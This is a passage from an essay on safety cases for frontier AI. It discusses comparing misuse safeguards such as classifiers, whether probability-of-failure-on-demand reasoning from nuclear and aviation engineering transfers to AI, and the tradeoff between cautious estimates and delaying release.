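Developers' research papers sometimes come closer to comparing safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report the cost, refusals and known vulnerabilities of three classifier systems that they improved on, and O'Brien and colleagues released models trained with several different filters. A developer could put this kind of comparison in its safety case with little extra work. It would also need to include other kinds of options, such as restricting access or delaying the release, because comparing four classifier systems can't show whether a classifier was the right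 choice.

### Does safety engineering transfer to AI?

There are good reasons to doubt that established safety engineering methods carry over to frontier AI. Engineers developed them for equipment that stays the same between tests, in settings they can describe, often with years of failure records. Frontier models change every few months, people use them for almost anything, and the most serious accidents may have no precedent. OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new and unexpected complexity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

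A safety case could even make matters worse by making a guess look precise. Someone could assign a classifier a pfd of 0.001, cite thousands of successful tests and produce a document that looks like the one for the whiskers. Managers might then accept a risk they would have refused if the engineers had admitted they didn't know the pfd.

Safety engineering already has a rule for systems that nobody can assess, which is to rely on them very little. If a developer assigned a classifier a probability of failure on demand of 0.3, the figure the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation allows for poorly justified software, it would have to reduce most of the risk in other ways, by isolating the model, limiting who can use it or removing the dangerous capability. OpenAI already reasons this way about research models when it refuses to rely on alignment alone.

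The rule is harder to accept once the public can use the model. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against a catastrophic kind of misuse and can claim a pfd of 0.3 for each. Even if they failed independently, which is unlikely, about 27 serious attempts in 1,000 would get past all three. A developer that took this figure seriously might conclude that none of its options was adequate and that it should wait. That could be a mistake, because the safeguards could be far better than anyone can show, and the delay would deprive people of a useful system.

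This reply also doesn't cover hazards that nobody has thought of, because a cautious pfd helps only with the dangers on the list, and a more capable model may create new ones. Every other way of deciding whether to release a model has the same limitation, and a written list at least gives outsiders something to criticise. For AI, the method seems useful mainly for deciding how little to rely on each safeguard, and much less so for calculating how safe the whole system is.
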